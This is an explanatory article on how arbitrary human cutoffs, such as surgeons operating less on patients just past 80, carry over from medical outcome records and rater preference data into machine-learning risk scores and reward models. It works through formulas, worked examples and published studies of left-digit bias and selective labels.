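# Detecting arbitrary human decision thresholds inherited through feedback and outcome data

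## What an inherited decision threshold is

People and institutions often use cutoffs to make decisions. A hospital treats patients whose blood test exceeds a certain value, and a university admits applicants above a certain mark. A machine-learning model trained on records of such decisions can reproduce the cutoff in its output, as though the patients or applicants changed at that value. The resulting step in the model's output is an inherited threshold.

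Whether a man has a heart attack two weeks before his 80th birthday or two weeks after it makes almost no medical difference. In either case, a surgeon has to decide whether to offer him a coronary bypass, an operation that may lengthen his life but can cause early complications and takes a long time to recover from. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman et al., 2020) found that the share of American Medicare patients with heart attacks who had the operation fell from 7.0% just before their 80th birthday to 5.3% just after it, though no guideline recommended operating less at 80.

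The hospital's record of the admission holds the man's age, his test results and whether he was alive a month later. A developer trains a model on many thousands of these records to predict death from what the staff knew on admission. If bypass surgery saves lives in this group, slightly more of the 80-year-olds die than their age and arteries would explain, because fewer of them had the operation. A model without surgery among its inputs cannot separate that effect from the effect of age, so its risk score steps up at 80. The step matches the deaths in the records, even though turning 80 does not suddenly make a heart weaker. If a hospital then uses the score to rule out patients who look too frail for surgery, it counts against the 80-year-old a risk that earlier surgeons helped to create by being reluctant to operate.

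In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that predicted mortality rose at age 80 in all three versions of an intensive-care dataset from one hospital. They matched the odd shapes of some other risk curves, such as the one for blood sodium, to changes in recorded treatment, but they inferred treatment's role in the age curve from its shape alone.

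### Terms

The running variable is the measured quantity on which a cutoff sits, here age. (Statisticians also call it the score, as Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025) note in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, but that word is better kept for the output of a model.) The cutoff is the value of the running variable at which people change what they do or how they rate, here the 80th birthday. The treatment probability is the share of cases at a given value of the running variable that receive the intervention. A jump is the difference between the limits of a curve just above and just below a cutoff $c$:

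$$\text{jump at } c = \lim_{x \downarrow c} f(x) - \lim_{x \uparrow c} f(x)$$

The curve $f$ can be the treatment probability, the death rate or a model's own output. In the bypass figures, the jump in treatment probability is roughly −1.7 percentage points. This is approximate because the figures are two-week averages on each side, not limits.

Outcome data are records of what happened after a decision, such as death, repayment or re-referral. An inherited threshold is a jump in a model's output that comes from a cutoff in the behaviour of the people who produced its training data. Such a cutoff does not always produce a jump in the model. Lengerich and colleagues chose models built from decision trees partly because smoother models, including neural networks, can miss a discontinuity in the data.

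### Preference data and reward models

Other training data record what people liked. Preference data show which of two or more responses people chose, or how they rated them, and developers of language models use them to train a reward model, a second model whose scores steer the first. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment: the preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new date, and the rejected one advises the student to plead busyness and leave it there. The reward model gives each response a number $r$, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability of choice:

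$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then has the language model answer new prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this procedure as one of several components of current language model training and calls its reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

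A cutoff could enter here too. Suppose raters in a hurry mark down any answer longer than 300 words. If a 301-word answer loses to an equally good 299-word answer in 73% of comparisons, the best-fitting scores drop by one point at 300 words, and reinforcement learning will favour answers just under 300 words. The running variable is length, and the "treatment" is a worse rating. This example is invented, and the evidence for real cases like it is much thinner than the evidence from hospitals.

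### Formal and informal cutoffs

A formal cutoff is one that somebody has written down, such as a guideline value, an eligibility score or a pass mark. In *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*, Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023) mention a recommendation to start medication when systolic blood pressure is above 130 mmHg, and a South African programme in which HIV patients became eligible for immediate drug treatment when their CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, was under 350 per microlitre. *Bayesian modelling for binary outcomes in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) takes its running example from British guidelines, which from 2008 to 2014 recommended statins for people with no history of cardiovascular disease whose ten-year risk of it exceeded 20%. Outside medicine, *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) uses the example of a scholarship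 for students who score at least 7 in an exam. A formal cutoff may still be poorly founded. *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) points out that some clinical thresholds rest on weak evidence or exploratory analyses.

The written threshold also does not always match the one in use. Cattaneo and Titiunik describe the D-dimer blood test for suspected clots in the lung, for which typical guidance recommended a scan above 500 ng/mL, while some hospitals used 460 or 470. In the Netherlands, some hospitals use a patient's age to choose how to fix an artificial joint to the bone, and each sets its own cutoff age. The national register collects the operations, but researchers could not see which hospital had performed each one, so the cutoffs affected the data but did not appear in them. *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff* (Kowalska,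 van de Wiel and van der Pas, 2024) reports this case. It also reanalyses the South African HIV records and locates the cutoff at a different point from the one the guidelines implied.

An informal cutoff is a triage rule that nobody wrote down. The drop in bypass surgery at 80 is one, and *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* (Luo, Ozed-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in chemotherapy. The doctors may not know that they follow any rule. Olenski and colleagues attribute their bypass result to left-digit bias, the habit of sorting numbers by their first digit, which also makes $4.99 look much cheaper than $5.00. Someone auditing a model can use a written guideline to decide where to look for a jump, but an informal cutoff could be at any value of any input.

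### Why a jump in one input is suspicious

Thresholds as such are unavoidable, since a surgeon cannot perform half a bypass. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, put it this way: evidence lies on a continuum, but a decision is categorical, to act or not to act. In the threshold model that they describe, a doctor should treat when the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease, $B$ the benefit of treatment to someone who has it and $H$ the harm to someone who does not. Treatment is then worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)H$, which rearranges to

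$$p > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit of tuberculosis treatment is about 36 times its harm. That puts the treatment threshold at a probability of 1 in 37, a little under 3%. *How do physicians decide to treat* explains that at this probability the physician is indifferent between treating and not treating.

But this threshold is on the overall balance of benefit and harm, and age is only one of the things that affect that balance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the net benefit of an operation is 100 minus the patient's age minus a frailty score, and that surgeons operate whenever the result is positive. If frailty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 40 at every age, surgeons operate on 52.5% of patients aged exactly 79, 50% of those aged exactly 80 and 47.5% of those aged exactly 81. Every surgeon follows a sharp rule, but the share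 of patients operated on has no jump at any age. One month of age changes it by about 0.2 of a percentage point, because only the few patients already close to the threshold cross it in that month.

The smoothness depends on the variation in frailty. If every patient had a frailty score of 20, the same rule would send all of them to surgery before their 80th birthday and none afterwards. A single input can legitimately produce a cliff when it is the only thing that distinguishes the cases, or the only thing the decision-maker knows. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) illustrates the second situation with the task of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best guess is "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. The proportion of males does not change abruptly at nine, and most ring counts include fairly similar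 numbers of males and females.

Doctors usually know much more about a patient than one number. They may also have reason to vary the threshold from patient to patient, which smooths the curve further. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls it curious that guidelines for preventive breast-cancer treatment use the same risk threshold whatever a woman's age and other illnesses, since these may change how much a wrong decision harms her.

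So when a treatment probability does jump at one value of one input, something other than a weighing of the whole case is probably at work. Shurtz (2022), in *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, models one candidate. The physician takes in the first digit of the patient's age fully and discounts the remaining years and months by a factor $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{perceived age} = 10 \times \text{first digit} + (1-\theta) \times \text{remaining years and months}$$

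With $\theta$ at one half, a doctor perceives a patient aged 79 years and 11 months as about 75, and a month later as 80. Under the invented surgical rule, these perceived ages make the share of patients who have the operation fall from about 63% to 50% in that month, instead of by 0.2 percentage points. Shurtz looked for the bias in how often doctors in Israeli clinics ordered basic tests, and found it only when they met patients they did not know. That fits the argument, since doctors have the least other information at these visits.

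A jump is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that a cutoff is arbitrary, since insurance cover or legal eligibility may change at the same birthday. A later section explains how to tell an arbitrary cutoff from a justified one. The signal is useful because the cases on either side of a cutoff are normally so alike. Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik observe that whether a blood-pressure cuff shows 129 or 130 depends more on the accuracy of the device, the support of the arm and the patient's nerves than on underlying health.

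### Why accuracy tests miss it

Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, records that they set aside before training. Hardt and Recht describe this test as a measure of performance on new data "from the very same process" as the training data, which is what one wants for most purposes. Here, though, the held-out patients saw the same surgeons, with the same reluctance at 80, so a model that has learned the effect of that reluctance predicts their deaths better than a model that has not.

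The arithmetic is short. Write $m(x)$ for the recorded death rate at age $x$ and $g(x)$ for the model's prediction. With deaths coded as 1 and survivals as 0, the expected squared error at that age is

$$m(x)\,(1 - m(x)) + (g(x) - m(x))^2$$

The first term is chance, which no model can remove. The second is zero only when the model reproduces the recorded rate, including the jump. If the rate is 18% just below 80 and 20% just above, and a smooth model predicts 19% on both sides, the second term is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, compared with about 0.15 for the chance term. Even that small penalty applies only to patients close to 80. A model that inherits the threshold is therefore more accurate on held-out data, but the difference is too small for anyone comparing two models to notice that only one has the jump.

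A similar failure, though without a cutoff, occurred in a real model that Lengerich and colleagues trained on records of pneumonia patients. The model predicted deaths about as well as neural networks did, but it gave patients with a history of asthma about 20% lower odds of dying. The researchers attributed this to the more aggressive care that such patients often receive. The model had learned the effect of treatment as if it were a low underlying risk, and its accuracy did not reveal the error.

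Data from a place with different habits can be a better test. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (2015) simulated patients with flu under several treatment regimes and found that risk scores fitted to outcomes under one regime generalised poorly to another. But this test can miss informal cutoffs that both places share. If doctors everywhere read 80 as "in the eighties", a second hospital's records will contain the same jump as the first's, and the model will pass there as well. Reward models have the same problem, because developers commonly check them by counting how often they pick the response that raters chose in held-out comparisons. If the raters share a dislike of answers over 300 words, a reward model that penalises those answers will pass the check.

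## Cutoffs measured in human decisions

Measuring a cutoff in human decisions requires many similar cases on both sides of it and a record of what the decision-maker did in each. Hospitals and insurers keep such records, so most of the well-measured examples are medical.

### Bypass surgery and chemotherapy at 80

The bypass figures come from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Olenski and colleagues compared patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 2006 and 2012 in the two weeks before their 80th birthday with those admitted in the two weeks after it. Surgeons operated on 308 of the 4,426 patients in the younger group and 265 of the 5,036 in the older one. The operation was about a quarter less common in the older group, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the surgery rate runs from 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The two groups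 had similar recorded characteristics. The researchers repeated the comparison around the 77th, 78th, 79th, 81st, 82nd and 83rd birthdays and found no difference. These repeated comparisons are the most persuasive part of the letter, because a gradual decline with age or a general effect of birthdays would have appeared in them too.

However, the group sizes are oddly uneven, with 610 (about 14%) more patients arriving after the birthday than before it. If heart attacks were spread evenly over the four weeks, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 200. Olenski and colleagues do not comment on this in the letter. An uneven count can be a sign that something besides the surgeons' decision changes at the cutoff, though this gap does not overturn their result.

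Boodman (2020), in *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag might influence…*, asked doctors outside the research team about the finding. George Tolis, a cardiac surgeon in Boston, asked whether anyone had referred the untreated patients to a surgeon. If nobody had, whoever makes referrals is applying the cutoff. Donald Redelmeier, a professor of medicine in Toronto, pointed out that the study cannot show which rate is right, since surgeons may operate too often on patients just before they turn 80 or too rarely just after.

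The evidence on chemotherapy is weaker. Luo and colleagues studied 5,304 patients aged 79 or 80 with early-stage pancreatic cancer, from an American registry that captures roughly 70% of new cancer diagnoses. Of the 79-year-olds, 50.3% received chemotherapy, compared with 45.1% of the 80-year-olds. Rates of surgery and radiation did not differ significantly. But the analysis used age in whole years, so the two groups were on average a year apart in age, not two weeks, and some of the gap could be ordinary decline with age.

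To check for this, Luo and colleagues looked at the neighbouring ages. The share of patients who had no treatment was 35% at 78, 37% at 79, 41% at 80 and 43% at 81. The largest step is at 80, but it is only about twice the size of the steps beside it. They also report that chemotherapy rates hardly differed between 78 and 79 (30% and 32%) or between 80 and 81 (30% and 29%). Those percentages match their figures for chemotherapy without surgery, which also differ by only two points between 79 and 80.

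They then applied regression discontinuity, which fits a curve on each side of a cutoff and measures the gap between the curves at the cutoff. Fitting straight lines gave a drop of 4.7 percentage points at 80, which chance would very rarely produce (p < 0.001). A more cautious version, which allows for error in the shape of the curves, also gave a drop, but its p-value of 0.09 was above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Patients' own choices may explain some of the drop, since recorded refusals of chemotherapy rose from 14% at 79 to 18% at 80.

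### Left-digit bias

Both groups of researchers suggest left-digit bias as the cause. In Shurtz's formula, where $\theta$ is the share of the later digits that a doctor ignores, perceived age jumps by $10\theta$ years at every birthday that ends in zero and does not jump at any other birthday. So if doctors' attention works this way, steps should appear at 60 and 70 as well as at 80, at least where a few years of perceived age would change the decision for enough borderline patients.

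Luo and colleagues tested for steps at ages 60 and 70 and found no significant ones. They note that 80 is a widely recognised clinical milestone and close to American life expectancy, so it may have a meaning ("octogenarian") that 70 lacks. The bypass letter compares only birthdays from 77 to 83, so it shows that 80 stands out from nearby ages, which fits either explanation.

Marginal Revolution's *Left Digit Bias in Medicine* (2023) reports that the economist Stephen Coussens examined more than five million patient records and found that emergency patients slightly over 40 were almost 10% more likely to be tested for a heart attack than patients slightly under 40. Doctors use 40 as a rule of thumb for when to suspect one. Patients just past 40 therefore receive more care, while those just past 80 receive less. In both cases doctors respond to the birthday as though it brought several years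 of extra risk, which is a reason to test at 40 but to avoid a major operation at 80. The article also reports that surgeons are more likely to use kidneys from donors who died at 69 than from donors just over 70, although the organs are equally viable.

Shurtz detected the bias only when patients saw a doctor other than their own. The records came from 11 clinics around Jerusalem, where the software displayed each patient's age in years and months, so 49.11 became 50.00 a month later. The analysis pooled all birthdays at ages ending in zero. In 7,098 visits to other doctors, the chance that the doctor ordered a blood test, urine test or X-ray rose by 4.5 percentage points at these birthdays, from a base of about 12%. In 25,695 visits to patients' own doctors, the rise was about one point and indistinguishable from zero.

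The contrast is not firmly established. The difference between the two kinds of visit is 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.3, so it could be close to zero. The 4.5-point jump shrinks to about two points when the comparison includes visits up to 100 days from the birthday.

Outside medicine, the best-known example is the price of used cars. Boodman describes a 2012 study of 22 million sales, which found that buyers pay noticeably less for a car once its odometer has passed a round number. In Marginal Revolution's example, a car with 39,990 miles sells for more than one with 40,005. Unlike a surgeon, a buyer can take a few cents off for every extra mile, so the sudden drop must come from how buyers read the number. A price is also a judgement of quality, so it is closer to a rating of a chatbot's answer than any of the hospital decisions are, though still very different.

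### Written rules and category labels

Doctors who follow a guideline also treat similar patients differently on either side of a number, but they do so because of a rule they know about, can explain and can choose to depart from. British statin prescribing is a well-documented case. Scott, Redaniel and colleagues (2022), in *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance*, studied 31,649 patients with QRISK scores between 10 and 30. The score estimates a patient's percentage risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Within 60 days, 9.7% of patients with a score of 19 received a prescription, compared with 18.1% of those with a score of 20, the guideline threshold. After allowing for the general upward trend, the researchers estimated the jump at 9.0 percentage points.

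This jump is much larger than the one in bypass surgery, yet more than four in five patients just above the line still went without a statin in those 60 days. A formal cutoff can produce a clear jump in the data even when most doctors appear to ignore it. Scott and colleagues separately examined practices that followed the rule more closely, where prescribing rose from 13.3% to 32.7%. That increase may overstate the guideline's effect in these practices, because they were identified by the size of the jump in their own prescribing, and some of those jumps may have been large by luck.

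Cattaneo and Titiunik describe the same comparison in a study by Goulden and colleagues of 156,028 emergency patients who had a D-dimer blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Patients above the cutoff were much more likely to have a scan that uses contrast dye, though doctors did not always follow the rule. Across the whole sample, patients above the cutoff were about ten years older than those below it (60 versus 50). The age difference was much smaller close to the cutoff, so comparing patients just above and just below it gives better evidence about the rule than comparing everyone above with everyone below.

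The location of a jump does not always show which kind of cutoff caused it. Guideline writers like round numbers too, and a QRISK score that goes from 19 to 20 crosses the statin threshold and also changes its first digit. Timing is a better test, because the authorities later lowered the threshold from 20 to 10. A jump caused by the guideline should have moved to 10, while one caused by left-digit bias should have stayed at 20. The records that Scott and colleagues used to select patients end in 2013, before the change.

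Shurtz faced the same ambiguity. Israeli doctors are supposed to offer an annual test for hidden blood in the stool from the age of 50, so use of that test could jump at 50 without any bias by the doctor, even though the risk of colon cancer rises smoothly with age. None of the tests in the main analysis had such a rule tied to a round birthday. But guidelines did recommend measuring cholesterol every five years from 35 or 40, which might have prompted doctors to order other tests at the same ages. Shurtz therefore reran the analysis without the group of blood tests that includes cholesterol. The jump with unfamiliar patients was 4.8 points, slightly larger than before.

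In TEDMED's *The surprising effects of left-digit bias on healthcare*, Anupam Jena, a physician and economist who co-wrote the bypass letter, says that emergency department doctors become more likely to prescribe opioids to patients with painful conditions such as fractures when those patients turn 18. No written medical rule sets this cutoff, and the first digit is the same at 17 and 18. Jena's explanation is that the patient has moved from the category of child to that of adult. A search for unrecorded cutoffs that checked only round numbers would miss this one.

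### Decisions without a jump

Some decisions show no jump even in very large datasets. Suzuki, Mizuno and colleagues (2024), in *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest*, analysed 384,200 cardiac arrests witnessed by a family member in Japan between 2005 and 2020. They chose these cases because the rescuers would have known the patient's age. They found no jump at 60, 70, 80 or 90 in what relatives did (chest compressions, mouth-to-mouth ventilation, use of a defibrillator), in what paramedics did, or in whether a physician gave advanced life support before the patient reached hospital.

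Relatives gave chest compressions in about 40% of cases, and the confidence interval for a change at the 80th birthday runs from a fall of 1.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.3. This clearly excludes a fall of about ten points, which would match the relative fall in bypass surgery, but a step of one point is still possible. Suzuki and colleagues also cite an earlier study of cardiac arrests inside hospitals, which found no effect of left-digit bias on survival or on how long staff continued resuscitation.

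They suggest that urgency leaves no time for the bias to affect decisions, and that surgery differs because patients take part in the decision over hours or days. This is hard to accept as it stands, because they argue in their introduction that fast decisions based on limited information should be especially prone to such biases. Decisions about emergency testing are also fairly quick, yet they show a clear step at age 40. A lack of discretion may be a better explanation. Japanese paramedics do not stop resuscitation before the patient reaches hospital, and a relative who sees someone collapse is not weighing a borderline case. Jena told Boodman that unconscious bias probably matters most when the decision about a patient is hard, and cardiac arrest may involve few such decisions.

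The null results are also useful because researchers who study left-digit bias choose the treatments and birthdays where they expect to find it, so the published examples probably make such steps look more common than they are.

### From decisions to outcomes

A cutoff in treatment changes outcomes only through the treatment, so the jump in an outcome is roughly the jump in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment on the patients whose care changed at the cutoff. Both numbers are often small, and their product can be too small to detect.

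In the pancreatic study, for example, median survival was 12.3 months for the 79-year-olds and 12.4 months for the 80-year-olds. After adjustment, the death rate at 80 was 1.00 times the rate at 79, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.07. The adjusted figure proves little by itself because the model adjusts for chemotherapy. It compares 79- and 80-year-olds who had the same treatment, so it would miss any effect that a treatment cutoff had on survival. The medians are not adjusted for treatment, and they differ by only 0.1 months.

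However, a gap in survival would have been nearly impossible to detect. Luo and colleagues found that the death rate was about 15% lower among patients who had chemotherapy. Even if chemotherapy caused all of that difference, giving it to 45% of patients instead of 50% would raise the overall death rate by a little under 1%, far inside the margin of error. So although the treatment records show a clear step at the cutoff, the survival results are equally consistent with a cutoff that does no harm and one that shortens a few patients' lives by some months.

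Whether the statin cutoff leaves a trace depends on the outcome. Scott and colleagues estimated that statins lowered total cholesterol by 1.33 mmol/L (interval 0.73 to 1.93) among patients who received them because their score had crossed 20. The intervals for cardiovascular disease and death were wide and included zero. Shurtz found no sign of the extra tests in later care, as patients just past a round birthday were no more likely to return to the clinic, receive antibiotics, or go on to a specialist or an emergency department.

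The bypass study has the opposite problem, a trace too large for the drop in surgery to explain fully. Olenski and colleagues estimated adjusted 30-day mortality at 17.7% before the 80th birthday and 19.8% after it, a difference of 2.1 percentage points, while the share of patients who had surgery fell by only 1.7 points. Even if every missing operation would have saved a life, the drop in surgery would account for only 1.7 of the 2.1 points. If surgery cut a patient's risk of dying within a month by ten percentage points, a large effect, the missing operations would add about 0.17 points to mortality. Surgery might even raise mortality in the first month because of its early complications. The confidence interval for the mortality gap extends down to 0.5 points, so chance may explain much of it. Other care may also change at 80, or the two groups may differ in ways that the records do not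 show.

The emergency-room study of 40-year-olds found a clearer effect. According to Shurtz, Coussens also found that patients who arrive just after their 40th birthday are 20% more likely to be diagnosed with ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, and that doctors miss fewer cases as a result. Doctors find more of the disease because they test more people, not because it becomes more common on the birthday. The decision to test therefore affects what the record contains even before any treatment begins.

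Whether a model learns a cutoff therefore depends on what it is trained to predict. A model that predicts heart-disease diagnoses from the emergency records could learn a large step at age 40. A model that predicts survival from the pancreatic records would find almost no step at age 80. If it were trained on the same patients to recommend what oncologists usually do, it could learn a drop of about five percentage points at that age.

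## How outcome records pass a cutoff to a model

### The observed-risk formula

The death rate in a hospital's records is an average over patients who had a treatment and patients who did not. Let $p(x)$ be the treatment probability at value $x$ of the running variable, $r_0(x)$ the risk that patients at that value face without the treatment, and $r_1(x)$ their risk with it. If treated and untreated patients at the same $x$ are otherwise comparable, the observed risk is

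$$m(x) = p(x)\,r_1(x) + (1 - p(x))\,r_0(x)$$

A model that has $x$ among its inputs, but not the treatment, learns something close to $m(x)$ from enough records.

Now let doctors follow a cutoff at $c$, so that the treatment probability jumps there from $p_-$ to $p_+$. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are both smooth at $c$, subtracting the observed risk just below the cutoff from the observed risk just above it leaves

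$$\text{jump in } m = (p_+ - p_-)\,(r_1(c) - r_0(c))$$

This is the exact form of the earlier rule of thumb, which multiplies the jump in treatment by the effect of treatment. For example, if the risk is 0.20 untreated and 0.12 treated, and doctors treat 30% of patients just below the cutoff and 80% just above it, the observed risk is 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.176 below the cutoff and 0.80 × 0.12 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.136 above it. The jump is −0.040, although patients on both sides have the same underlying risk. An accurate model gives a patient just above the cutoff a risk four percentage points lower than a patient just below it, only because doctors treated more of the earlier patients above the cutoff.

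A cutoff leaves no jump in the outcome if the treatment makes no difference to it at that point, however sharply doctors change their behaviour. Lengerich and colleagues simulated a treatment that harms patients with mild disease and helps those with severe disease. A rule that starts treatment exactly where the two risk curves cross produces a continuous risk curve, and a rule that starts it too late produces a sudden drop. (This counts only deaths. Side effects or cost could be good reasons to start later.)

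*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses the term decision dependency for the general problem that recorded outcomes reflect past decisions as well as the underlying risk, which can happen without a cutoff. Its main example is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate, and an investigation can bring a family counselling and home visits. In one real dataset, staff investigated about half of the calls, and 25% of the children were the subject of another call within six months. The paper estimates that this figure would have been 30% if staff had investigated nobody and 20% if they had investigated everybody. The observed 25% is midway between the two, as the formula requires when $p$ is one half. Someone deciding whether to leave a family alone needs the 30% figure, but a model trained on all the records predicts 25% on average.

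*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) points out that a correct model of untreated risk then looks inaccurate in the usual tests. In the worked example, a model that estimated this risk at its true value of 20% would seem to overestimate the death rate by 2.4 percentage points below the cutoff and 6.4 above it.

### When treated and untreated patients differ

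The assumption that treated and untreated cases at the same $x$ are comparable is strong, and nobody can test it with the records alone. Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable for the hotline, because the data hold most of what the call screeners use to decide. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, are more doubtful that it holds for homelessness services. Caseworkers there decide who gets housing using both a standard survey and things they notice in person but never log, such as a client's social connections or apparent resilience.

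Changing the worked example shows what can go wrong. Half of the patients near the cutoff are now severe cases, with an untreated risk of 30%, and half are mild cases, with an untreated risk of 10%. Treatment cuts everyone's risk by two fifths, so the average risk is still 20% without treatment and 12% with it. Doctors can tell severe cases from mild ones, but the records do not distinguish them. Below the cutoff, doctors treat 30% of patients, all of them severe. Above it, they treat every severe case and some of the mild ones, or 80% of patients in total.

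The observed risk now falls from 16.4% to 12.8%. The drop is 3.6 points instead of 4.0 because most of the patients who gain treatment at the cutoff are mild cases, who benefit less.

A direct comparison of treated and untreated patients is much more misleading. Below the cutoff, 18% of treated patients die, compared with 15.7% of untreated ones, so a treatment that helps everybody looks harmful. The death rate among untreated patients then drops from 15.7% to 10% at the cutoff, because doctors treat all the severe cases above it. Training a model only on untreated patients is a standard remedy when the groups are comparable, but here it would give the model a larger jump than training on all the records. The model would also estimate the risk without treatment at far below the true 20% on both sides of the cutoff. Edmonds and colleagues warn of the same error in housing, where a learned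 score gives too little priority to people whom caseworkers had helped because of unrecorded circumstances.

### How sicker patients come to look safer

Doctors often treat a threshold as a rough guide and weigh it against other factors, so treatment becomes more common over a range of values instead of at a single one. Lengerich and colleagues ran eight simulations, pairing each of four assumptions about a treatment's effect with both strict and loose adherence to a threshold. Strict adherence could produce a jump in observed risk. Loose adherence turned the jump into a hump, in which risk rises, falls and may rise again as patients get sicker.

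The slope of the observed-risk curve explains the hump. Differentiating the formula for comparable patients gives

$$m'(x) = p\,r_1' + (1-p)\,r_0' - p'\,(r_0 - r_1)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary rise in risk as the disease gets worse. The last is the reduction from treating a larger share of patients. Where it exceeds the other two combined, observed risk falls while underlying risk keeps rising. Loose adherence to the cutoff does not guarantee a fall. If the share treated rises slowly with severity, or treatment does little good, the curve only becomes flatter.

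The table extends the first worked example. Untreated risk rises by two percentage points for every ten-unit increase in a blood test value, and treatment always cuts it by two fifths. Under the sharp cutoff, doctors treat 30% of patients with values below 100 and 80% of those above. Under the gradual one, the share treated rises steadily from 30% at a value of 90 to 80% at 110.

| Blood test | Untreated risk | Observed risk, sharp cutoff | Observed risk, gradual cutoff |
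|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 90 | 18% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 20% | 17.6% just below, 13.6% just above | 15.6% |
| 110 | 22% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 120 | 24% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Patients at 110 are sicker than patients at 90, but fewer of them die, because more of them are treated. The gradual rule produces no jump, so an auditor who looked only for jumps would miss the problem. Lengerich and colleagues report humps like this in hospital mortality curves for blood sodium and creatinine.

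The prediction becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide whom to treat. If the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15.5%, it treats the patient at 90 but not the patient at 110, whose predicted risk is 15% but whose risk without treatment is 22%. Patients at 110 lose the treatment because it lowered the risk recorded for earlier patients like them. Retraining the model on the new records would reveal their risk without treatment, but only after some of them had died, and the newly treated patients at 90 would then look safer than they are. The same prediction would do no harm in a forecast of deaths if care stays as it is, because that is what the model has learned to predict.

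### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Unlike in the examples so far, the decision often determines whether an outcome is recorded at all. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how well a candidate works only after hiring them, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody learns whether a defendant held in jail until trial would have failed to appear in court. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

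A cutoff in testing can make selective labels jump in either direction. *Screening and Selection* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) studied privately insured American women around age 40, when a recommendation to have regular mammograms began to apply to them. The share who had a mammogram in a given year jumped from 10% to 35%. Among the women who had one, the share diagnosed with cancer fell from 0.84% to 0.56%.

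That means mammograms found about 8 cancers per 10,000 women just before 40 and about 20 just after. If a developer counted unscreened women as free of cancer, the model's predicted risk would more than double at 40, but if the developer left them out, it would fall by a third. Neither shift reflects a change in the women's health. The fall occurs because women who sought a mammogram before anyone recommended it were more likely to have cancer than those who came because of the recommendation.

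Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, tried to measure how far selective labels distort predictions of heart attack. They used 246,265 emergency visits to one large hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors used a stress test or catheterisation (passing an instrument into the arteries) to check for a blocked coronary artery after only 2.9% of the visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result. The other 97% of visits had no result.

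Researchers trained a model to predict a positive test result from what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. In the held-out records, doctors had found 266 positive cases. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would find another 2,738, which the researchers call implausibly large. The doctors had information that the model lacked, including the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

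The model exaggerated the risk of untested patients, but its ranking still picked out people whom doctors had missed. Because untested patients had no test results, Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted deaths and serious heart problems in the 30 days after the visit. Of all untested patients, 1.1% had such an event, compared with 15.6% of those in the highest of ten risk groups. Clinical rules suggest considering a test when the chance is above 2%.

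They also compared staff shifts that tested many patients with those that tested few. High-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. In their example of a Monday evening, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients and the lowest-testing shifts tested 16.8%, a difference of 3.1 points. If those were the shifts behind the mortality figure, about four in five of the extra tests would have had to save a life.

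Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that even the ranking can fail. They trained three models on the ECGs of catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770 on catheterised patients. On untested patients, with death or serious heart trouble within 30 days as the outcome, they were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to be safer.

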